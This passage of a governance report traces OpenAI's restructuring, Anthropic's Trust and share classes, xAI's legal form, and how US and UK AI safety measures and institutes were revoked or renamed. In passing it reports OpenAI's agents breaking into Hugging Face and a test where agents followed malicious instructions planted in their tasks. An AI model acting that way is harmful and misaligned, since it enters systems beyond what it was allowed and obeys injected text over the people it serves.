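Paying staff in shares makes the pressure worse. Suppose an engineer holds $2 million of shares and her board makes a decision that will sharply lower their price. If a rival offers to replace the shares, moving protects her $2 million whatever her colleagues do, while staying helps the mission only if most of them stay too. She is in the same position as the shareholder with the $105 offer. Olson's theory of groups also implies that investors have an advantage, because they are few and have billions at stake. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, the largest possible group, which has never organized to defend the nonprofit.

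Wolf's theory of nonmarket failure, which covers charities as well as government agencies, suggests another explanation. A nonprofit board has no owners to satisfy, so it may go uncorrected until it makes a serious mistake. If the board then loses power, that mistake is part of the reason.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and its investors, 2019–2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had decided that donations could never pay for the computing power they needed, so they set up a "capped-profit" company underneath the nonprofit. The earliest investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Investors got no seats on the board, and OpenAI warned them to think of their money almost as a donation. Musk, an early funder who later sued over the change, had also agreed in 2018 that OpenAI would probably need major investors,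 according to evidence described in SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* points out that the directors could do this only because they had no duty to increase anyone's profits. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote and almost no warning. But it supplied OpenAI's computing power and offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the deal in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed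 him kept his seat.

The crisis did not change the nonprofit's legal powers, but it changed what people expected to happen if the board used them. The episode closely fits Tallarita's account, since investors without votes and staff with shares reversed a decision that the board was entitled to make.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety. An outside review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The directors also gave staff almost no explanation, so employees had reasons to back Altman that were unrelated to their shares. Wolf's kind of failure and market failure probably both contributed, and nobody can say how the staff would have behaved if they had owned no shares.

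### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

Investors then began to make their funding conditional on changes to OpenAI's corporate structure. The company's late-2024 funding would turn into debt unless it made those changes. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, led a round of up to $40 billion in March 2025 but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

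In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend the proceeds on health, education and science, but would no longer control the company. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets that the nonprofit controlled. The board refused, but the offer made it harder for OpenAI to put a low price on what the nonprofit was giving up.

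In May 2025 OpenAI retreated and said that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it had decided this after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI is based in California and its companies are registered in Delaware, and the attorney general supervises charities in both states. Charitable assets must keep serving the purpose donors gave them for, so either attorney general could have gone to court to stop the conversion.

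OpenAI retreated on control of its board but still intended to remove the caps on profit, and SoftBank remained an investor. That suggests investors cared more about their returns than about who appointed the directors, and that the officials' main condition did them little harm.

### The October 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new public benefit corporation, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time.

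Whether that was a fair price depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for simplicity, that the old caps would have given investors and staff the first $200 billion OpenAI ever paid out, and the nonprofit everything after that.

| Total that OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | $0 | $39 billion |
| $270 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
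| $1 trillion | $800 billion | $260 billion |

The Foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI is merely a large company, and much worse if it becomes the most profitable one in history. The caps were meant for the second case, to give the public most of the wealth if AI produced it on an unprecedented scale. The table leaves out the Foundation's right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would recover some of the difference.

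The attorneys general let the deal through on conditions:

| Condition | What it does |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company | Investors cannot vote out the board |
| On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission | Shareholders' losses are no excuse for a risky decision |
| A safety committee that belongs to the Foundation can halt a release | It may do so even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards |
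| The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board | At least one overseer has no duty to the business |
| Within a year, at least two Foundation directors must be outside the company's board | The two boards can't be identical |
| OpenAI must tell the officials before it makes major changes to its governance | The states get time to object |

In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings but does not vote there.

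The next table puts the steps together.

| Step | Who held power before | Who held it afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Capped-profit company, 2019 | The nonprofit's board, with no investors | The same board, now dependent on investors whose profits had a ceiling |
| Altman's dismissal and return, November 2023 | A board that could dismiss the chief executive | A new board with the same right, and staff and Microsoft with a proven way to reverse it |
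| Plan of December 2024 | The nonprofit | The public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit as a shareholder and grant-maker (never carried out) |
| Retreat of May 2025 | The nonprofit, awaiting conversion | The nonprofit, but with no more caps on profit to come |
| Recapitalization, October 2025 | The nonprofit, with a claim on everything above the caps | The Foundation, with 26 percent and the choice of directors; investors, with unlimited profits; two states, with conditions they can enforce |

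Neither view clearly predicted the part officials played. The market-failure view implied that capital would win, which could explain why investors got rid of the caps, but it did not cover state charity law. The government-failure view implied that officials would readily approve the deal, because the gains went to a few rich firms while the losses were spread over everybody. Its supporters can partly answer that rich firms were also on the other side. Musk and Meta, both competitors of OpenAI, had urged officials to stop the conversion, which fits Stigler's account of companies that want the state to hold back a rival. But dozens of California charities also campaigned against the plan, and they had no such motive.

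Earlier conversions of charities into for-profit companies made some intervention likely. When Blue Cross of California became a for-profit insurer in the 1990s, it first offered the public very little, and state regulators held out until it endowed two foundations with about $3 billion. A forecaster who knew that case would have expected OpenAI to pay for its conversion, but would not have expected its nonprofit to keep the right to choose the directors, since Blue Cross's charities did not.

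### Musk's suit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the trial took about a month in spring 2026. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Reports of the damages he sought range from $79 billion to $150 billion.

On May 18, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk argued that he had understood the full extent of the change at OpenAI only in 2023. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed those claims, along with the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI abandon its mission. An antitrust claim about OpenAI's fundraising remained open.

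The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the verdict form asked only about timing. The jury therefore never considered whether OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves at the charity's expense. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The case is no evidence either way on whether the conversion was proper, but it shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce a charity's mission in court, which leaves the job to state officials. California has since sued over the agent incidents of 2026 and named the Foundation in its suit.

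### Whether the Foundation's control is real

People who think the control is real can point out that the Foundation can replace every director, its safety committee can stop a launch, and two attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI ignores the conditions. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than the earlier plan, which would have left the nonprofit handing out grants.

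Those who call the Foundation's control nominal point first to its directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board and so are largely supervising themselves. Aprill said it would be "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the safety committee can stop a release only by overruling a decision management has already made.

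The Foundation's wealth gives its directors a stronger financial reason to approve releases than the old nonprofit's directors had. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in 2026. If halting a release cut that by a tenth, the Foundation's 26 percent stake would lose about $22 billion, which it meant to spend on curing diseases. The directors could sincerely believe that a launch served humanity both as a product and as a source of grants. The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions doesn't remove this temptation, because the money is now part of how the Foundation carries out its mission.

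The strongest argument against the nonprofit having real control of OpenAI is still November 2023, when it used its undisputed right to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the decision last. The attorneys general strengthened that legal right, but the staff still own shares and rivals still want to hire them. However, a safety committee that stops one release asks much less of the staff than a board that dismisses their leader, so they might accept its decision.

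Only a conflict would settle the question, for instance if the committee stopped a release that Altman wanted. OpenAI held back models in 2026, but outsiders can't tell from a pause that management chose whether the committee could have imposed one. Aprill also notes that companies have to publish very little about how they govern themselves, so the committee could be changing decisions in private, or it could be meeting no resistance because it asks for little.

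### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and designed their own company with OpenAI's structure in mind. They made it a public benefit corporation and set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained in 2023 that the Trust's share of the board would grow in stages to a majority within four years. In December 2023 the Trust chose one of the five directors.

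After Altman's dismissal, customers and investors asked Anthropic's general counsel whether the same could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. A spokesperson explained in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the Trust cannot remove the chief executive or any other employee. It can only choose directors, who owe duties to shareholders as well as to the mission. The law professor Gillian Hadfield, who had discussed the design with Anthropic, thought a similar crisis was still possible.

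Critics had the opposite worry. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The company's outside lawyers confirmed in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could override it, though the required majority would rise over time. The critics' concern was reasonable because Amazon and Google were then supplying most of Anthropic's capital.

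Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that it filed in October before its listing, made the arrangement much clearer. It has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
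| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the vote however many Class A shares Anthropic issues, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. The seven founders each have one vote on how to use it, so Dario Amodei does not control it alone. Outside investors, who supplied nearly all the money, can't outvote the founders on any matter put to shareholders generally.

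Capital, then, did not weaken the Trust's formal power, and this case contradicts the prediction more directly than any other in this section. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by June 2026, and over those years the Trust went from choosing one of five directors to choosing four of seven.

The fourth of those seats is less secure than the others. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust nominates that director but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on the nominating committee, which Nasdaq would normally require to be independent. If the founders rejected every candidate, the Trust and the shareholders would have three directors each.

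Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, so the power to override it has shifted toward insiders and away from investors such as Amazon and Google. Employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This weakens the motive that Tallarita's argument relies on, though many employees will also keep shares for themselves. The founders have promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth, but the remaining fifth of their Anthropic stake would be worth about $30 billion. They owned about 10 percent of the company at the listing, worth nearly $150 billion by a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

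If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which the founders' special share lapses. The Trust would keep its seats and become the most powerful body in the company. Until then, Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic, and he sees the Trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety. The Trust's membership partly supports this view. Its chair works in global health, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the trustee added in January 2026, is an expert in law and international affairs. The board's safety committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Christiano, one of the Trust's first members and its best-known safety researcher, now works at the OpenAI Foundation.

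The Trust also does not run the business. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. This was the most consequential safety decision in the company's public record, and the Trust did not prevent it, though the trustees may well have agreed with the change.

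The duty of a public benefit corporation adds little. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the company's purpose, and courts defer to any reasonable, informed decision. The duty therefore does more to protect directors who put the mission first than to constrain those who don't. Anthropic told investors that its mission might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so a shareholder who objects later will have a weak case.

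Investors without votes can still exert pressure, as Microsoft did in 2023. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares alongside its listing, and several of them also supply the company. finanzen.at's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at about $901 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $71 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Mowshowitz quotes reporting that Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts and must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity.

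A company with bills like that can't stop selling for long, whoever appoints its directors. The Trust, the founders and the public benefit duty all protect Anthropic from impatient shareholders, but they don't provide the money for its cloud bill. Less than two weeks after the listing, Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model, so public ownership had not ruled out every sacrifice. But the delay was short, and the company had just received $107 billion.

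### xAI's public benefit status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of the same legal form. It had no equivalent of the Trust or the Foundation, so its only safeguard was the directors' duty to consider the public. xAI gave that up in May 2024, the month it announced a $6 billion funding round. It did not announce the change, which became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. In the meantime, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, and his lawyer continued to describe xAI as a benefit corporation in court papers.

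xAI merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025 and with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX then listed its shares in June, in a structure that concentrated power in Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

The timing of the change fits the prediction, but xAI is a poor test of it. Musk controlled the company before and after, so investors took no power from an independent body. He could have dropped the status to please investors or to avoid the paperwork, and he has given no public reason that would show which. The case mainly shows that the legal form means little when nobody outside management has the power to defend it.

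| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Trust | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors it chooses | All | Four of seven, one with others' consent | No such body |
| Its financial stake | 26% | None | None |
| Power to halt a release | Yes, through its safety committee | No direct power | None |
| Who can overrule or restrain it | State officials can enforce its conditions | Founders and employees together | Musk decides |

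### Verdict on prediction 3

OpenAI fits the prediction that capital weakens a mission-bound body's control. Its nonprofit lost its claim on profits above the caps, and after November 2023 it could no longer dismiss the chief executive without expecting a revolt. Investors had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on a restructuring, which is the mechanism the theory describes.

The evidence on Anthropic is inconclusive. Two conditions together would count against the prediction, and Anthropic has met the first by raising about as much money as any company ever has while the Trust's formal powers grew. The second is that the Trust uses those powers even when doing so hurts the company, and there is no public example of that. xAI had no mission-bound body to weaken, so it doesn't test the prediction.

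OpenAI's case is only moderate evidence for the market-failure view. Many charities that build a large business eventually lose some control of it, so an outsider with no theory might have put the chance at 60 percent, while a believer in the market-failure view might have said 85 percent. The believer's Brier score is then 0.02 and the outsider's 0.16. The likelihood ratio of 1.4 moves a reader from even odds to 59 percent. A bolder believer might have given an 80 percent chance in December 2024 that the nonprofit would lose the right to appoint OpenAI's directors. That forecast would have scored 0.64, because two state officials intervened and the nonprofit kept the right.

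## How governments reversed and renamed their AI safety measures

The attorneys general who preserved the nonprofit's control of OpenAI relied on charity law that is older than the company. But presidents and ministers adopted the first American and British measures on advanced AI without a new statute, so a successor could drop them without a vote. Prediction 5 is that such measures end when power changes hands. Prediction 6 is that governments rename and redirect agencies to suit current priorities.

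### What Biden's order required

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies on how to carry out existing law. Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave agencies tasks on subjects including immigration, competition, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. Most of the order bound only the government, but Section 4.2 put duties on companies.

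Under that section, any company training, or planning to train, a powerful enough model had to tell the Commerce Department about its training work, the security of its model weights, and the results of its safety tests. Anyone who acquired a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

| What a company had to report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | More than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) in training |
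| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data center with very fast internal connections | A theoretical top speed of 10²⁰ operations per second |

A cluster at the order's threshold for clusters, running at its full theoretical speed, would need 10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 1 million seconds, or about 12 days, to train a model at the threshold for models. At a third of that speed, it would need five weeks. When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model had exceeded the model threshold, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of it. The order was therefore aimed at the next generation of models.

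Companies had to report test results to the Commerce Department, but they did not need permission to release a model. A company could have released one the day after reporting alarming results.

The legal basis for these duties was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued that Biden had exceeded his authority under it. Earlier presidents had used the act to deal with shortages of physical goods, and the institute considered its definition of national defense too narrow to support power over AI. Biden's defenders could answer that the Commerce Department had long used the act to send compulsory surveys to whole industries, and that asking for information is much milder than ordering production. No court settled the question while the order was in force. In September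 2024 the department proposed a rule to require quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

### What fell and what survived

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) canceled it along with many other Biden measures and gave no reason specific to AI. In the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, a second list issued that March, Trump put the number canceled on the first day at 78. He also had to notify Congress, which he did in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), because one part of Biden's order relied on emergency powers over foreign transactions. Under that part, American cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

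On January 23 Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, to suspend or rewrite whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI, and to draw up an action plan, which appeared in July 2025. In December Trump built on the January order with *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

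The revocation removed less than the headlines implied:

| Part of Biden's program | What happened to it under Trump |
|---|---|
| Companies' reports on large models and clusters | Ended |
| Rules on how agencies use AI themselves | Rewritten in April 2025, keeping a chief AI officer in each agency and extra checks on high-risk uses |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Trump ordered a rewrite in May 2025 |
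| Voluntary guidance on managing AI risks | Kept, but the 2025 plan called for cutting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
| Shared computing power for academic researchers | Continued |
| AI Safety Institute | Kept and renamed |

The reporting duty was the only item in the table that required anything of the largest AI companies, and it disappeared completely. The surviving items mostly spend public money, give advice or organize the government itself. This fits the government-failure view better than the number of surviving items suggests, because the requirement that disappeared applied to a small, well-organized industry. But the reporting duty also had the weakest legal basis, and Trump's objection to it was ideological as well as commercial.

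### How often presidents revoke orders

Presidents seldom revoke executive orders, though commentators often say that a new president can do so easily. In *The Political Determinants of Executive Order Longevity*, Sharece Thrower (2017) examined every order that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which estimates how the chance of an event changes with time and conditions. The chance of revocation depended both on the circumstances in which a president had signed the order and on the politics of later years. One result, which Thrower summarizes in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, is that orders last longer if a president made them while in conflict with another branch of government, because those orders tend to be of higher quality and to command more agreement.

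*Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript on the same subject, also counts amendments. Of the orders presidents issued between 1949 and 2013, they or their successors revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and left half unchanged.

Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, extended Thrower's data to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents never revoked 74 percent of the non-ceremonial ones. An order had an 11 percent chance of being revoked in the next presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the signer's party had controlled both houses of Congress. Much revocation is routine upkeep, since presidents of the signer's own party made most revocations, and in 29 percent of them the president was canceling his own order.

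These figures give a starting estimate of roughly 13 to 15 percent for the chance that Biden's order would be revoked. Having a successor from the other party raised the chance, while Republican control of the House when Biden signed the order lowered it. An analyst who relied on the long-run record alone would have expected the order to survive.

That analyst would have missed how much the practice has changed. The next table covers the last five presidents who took over from the other party. The order totals come from the official numbering. The revocation counts come from *Between Two Fires* for the first three rows and from Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* for the last two.

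| New president | Orders the predecessor had signed | Revoked early in the new term | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2001 | 364 | 25 in the first year | 7% |
| Barack Obama, 2009 | 291 | 9 in the first year | 3% |
| Donald Trump, 2017 | 276 | 11 in the first year | 4% |
| Joe Biden, 2021 | 220 | 42 in the first 100 days | 19% |
| Donald Trump, 2025 | 162 | 91 in the first two months | 56% |

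The periods in the table get shorter from top to bottom, so the increase is steeper than the percentages indicate. Rudalevige (2026), in *Swept Away*, describes revoking a predecessor's orders as standard practice that Trump took much further, eventually canceling more than 100 directives going back six decades.

In November 2023, before Trump had promised to cancel the order, a fair forecaster would have known about Biden's 19 percent and seen that the order was prominent and its subject contested. A reasonable estimate of the chance that Republicans would revoke it if they won the election would have been 40 percent. By late 2024, after the promise and the vote, a reasonable estimate would have been well over 90 percent. The theory of government failure therefore deserves some credit for Wolfe's remark on the order, which came a month before the promise, and almost none for forecasts made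 after the election.

Lowande and Poznansky also help to explain why parts of Biden's program outlived the order. They separate orders whose results are hard to undo, such as those that sell land or declassify documents, from orders that only set rules for the future. Presidents revoked 21 percent of the orders with lasting results and 30 percent of the others. Biden's order mostly set rules and asked for reports, which made it easier to cancel. But by January 2025 agencies had hired people, signed agreements and bought computing time, and Trump's revocation of the order did not reverse any of that.

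### The American institute

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced an AI safety institute while at an international summit in England, two days after Biden signed his order, which doesn't mention one. She placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets measurement standards. This placement probably helped the institute survive, since revoking the order did not abolish it. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024.

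The US AI Safety Institute could not compel companies to do anything. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. With its British counterpart, it then tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December, and published both reports. In the second test, o1 solved three cryptography problems that none of the comparison models had solved, but otherwise performed about the same. The institutes found this small difference in a dangerous skill before the model's public release, which was the purpose of the agreements.

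Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, and the American delegation to that month's Paris summit included nobody from the institute. On June 3, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He accused his predecessors of using national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

Lutnick's instructions changed the work less than his remarks suggested. The center would still make voluntary agreements with companies and test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Its new tasks were to assess foreign models, including any hidden back doors, and to oppose foreign rules that burdened American firms. Its best-known publication that year was a September report on DeepSeek, a Chinese company. According to the center, software agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average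 12 times more likely than those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The center also kept testing American models, but outsiders learned of this mainly from the companies. For example, OpenAI disclosed that the center had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which the company then fixed.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the government hired a new director for the center in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The center's budget was still $10 million a year.

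The White House was also gaining control of the center. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to run it jointly: Michael Kratsios, who directs science policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that three senior staff would move to the White House and answer to the two men. Critics told the Associated Press that officials close to the president might alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others argued that being close to him might bring the center prominence and perhaps money.

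The center changed its name again that autumn, after Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Some technical work continued through these changes. In July, NIST launched a program that grades AI models in selected areas with exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping test data private makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. In October, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test developed in partnership with the center to help agencies judge whether a model is dangerous in chemistry (FedScoop, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Anyone can now learn how the government might measure a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry, but not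 how any particular model scored when the center examined it.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute began in the same month, also had no statute behind it, and soon faced a change of governing party. It grew out of the £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had set up earlier in 2023. The government renamed the task force the Frontier AI Taskforce before turning it into the institute that November.

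Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute, though in August it shelved £1.3 billion of Conservative promises on computing, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying that nobody had budgeted for them. It revived the supercomputer the following year. Labour had also said that it would give the institute a legal basis, but it had introduced no bill to do so by the end of 2025.

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and set up a team to study the criminal use of AI. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, responded to suspicions of a retreat by saying security had been its focus from the start. The record mostly supports him. The institute's tests had always concentrated on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and whether users could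 get around a model's safeguards. After the renaming, it started a £15 million fund for safety research on keeping AI under human control. In December 2025 it published a report on trends across more than 30 models it had tested, and it was still publishing evaluations in 2026.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | A Democratic administration, November 2023 | A Conservative government, November 2023 |
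| Change of governing party | January 2025 | July 2024 |
| Later names | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (autumn 2026) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| Yearly budget | $10 million in both 2024 and 2026 | About $80 million, going by the Associated Press's comparison |
| Published evaluations | Stopped by August 2026 | Continued in 2026 |

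The British and American institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names within four months of each other, but the new names are a poor guide to how their work changed. The British institute gave up only a few topics that had never been central to it. The American institute kept the same budget and much the same list of dangers, but it lost its leaders and stopped publishing, and neither change coincided with the renaming. It published its DeepSeek report after it was renamed in 2025, so the renaming cannot be why it stopped publishing in 2026.

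The British institute survived because the next government wanted it, and its large budget had already paid for staff and equipment that the new ministers found useful. In the United States, the two parties disagreed about whether AI safety was the government's job at all. The protections that Moe expected founders to build into an agency cannot explain the difference, because neither institute had any; the British one is part of a government department.

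### Summits and the network of institutes

The international summits changed their names even faster.

| Date | Place | Name | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the European Union agree that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | 16 companies promise to publish safety frameworks |
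| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | A statement on open and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain decline to sign |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | An emphasis on access to AI and economic development |

US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He said he had come to talk about opportunity.

A different government chose each summit's name, so the sequence of names may not show a steady loss of interest. France wanted investment and India wanted access for poorer countries, and neither had ever promised to hold a meeting about catastrophes. Only the British and American governments could be said to have changed their minds. The governments at the first summit, at Bletchley Park, commissioned a scientific review of the risks. That review, the *International AI Safety Report*, has kept its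 title, and its second full edition appeared just before the Delhi summit.

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then its members had run several joint tests, on subjects such as how well a model's safeguards hold up in different languages. The new name describes that work more precisely than the old one, but it also let the American member avoid belonging to an organization with "safety" in its name.

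### Washington's return to testing in 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies for early access to their most advanced models. He had postponed the signing in May. An earlier outline gave the government 90 days to examine a model before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the final version allows less time and also offers early access to some operators of critical infrastructure. The order prohibits any requirement for a license or for approval before release. The magazine considered the final terms more favorable to industry than the outline.

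The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for members of Congress, notes that some of the tasks in Trump's 2026 order resemble those in the Biden order he had revoked. Both presidents treated powerful models as tools with civilian and military uses that the government should see early. Biden required large developers to report their own test results, while Trump invites them to submit their models. The 2026 order is more ambitious on this point, because the government learns more from examining a model itself than from reading the developer's report. But it depends on companies agreeing to take part, and on a testing center that had no permanent head by the autumn.

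That summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and several companies disclosed similar incidents. On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

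The Accord is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four layers of control:

- monitoring of models, in training and in use, for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for attempts to gain access to systems they should not enter
- a team inside the company that checks whether this monitoring works
- an outside auditor who checks it independently
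- a committee of independent directors who read the auditors' findings and make the company fix problems

These promises are better designed than the White House commitments of July 2023, which had no auditor and no board committee. Wang and colleagues had found the largest gaps where outsiders could not see what companies were doing, and an auditor could close them. But the companies hire the auditors, and the Accord carries no penalty. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the controls do not appear to apply to the rest of the industry. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, did not sign. Biden's reporting requirement would have been mandatory for every developer above the threshold.

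Trump called the Accord "morally binding." It might gain some legal force indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, including by falsely claiming to follow the Accord. The commission is already investigating several AI companies.

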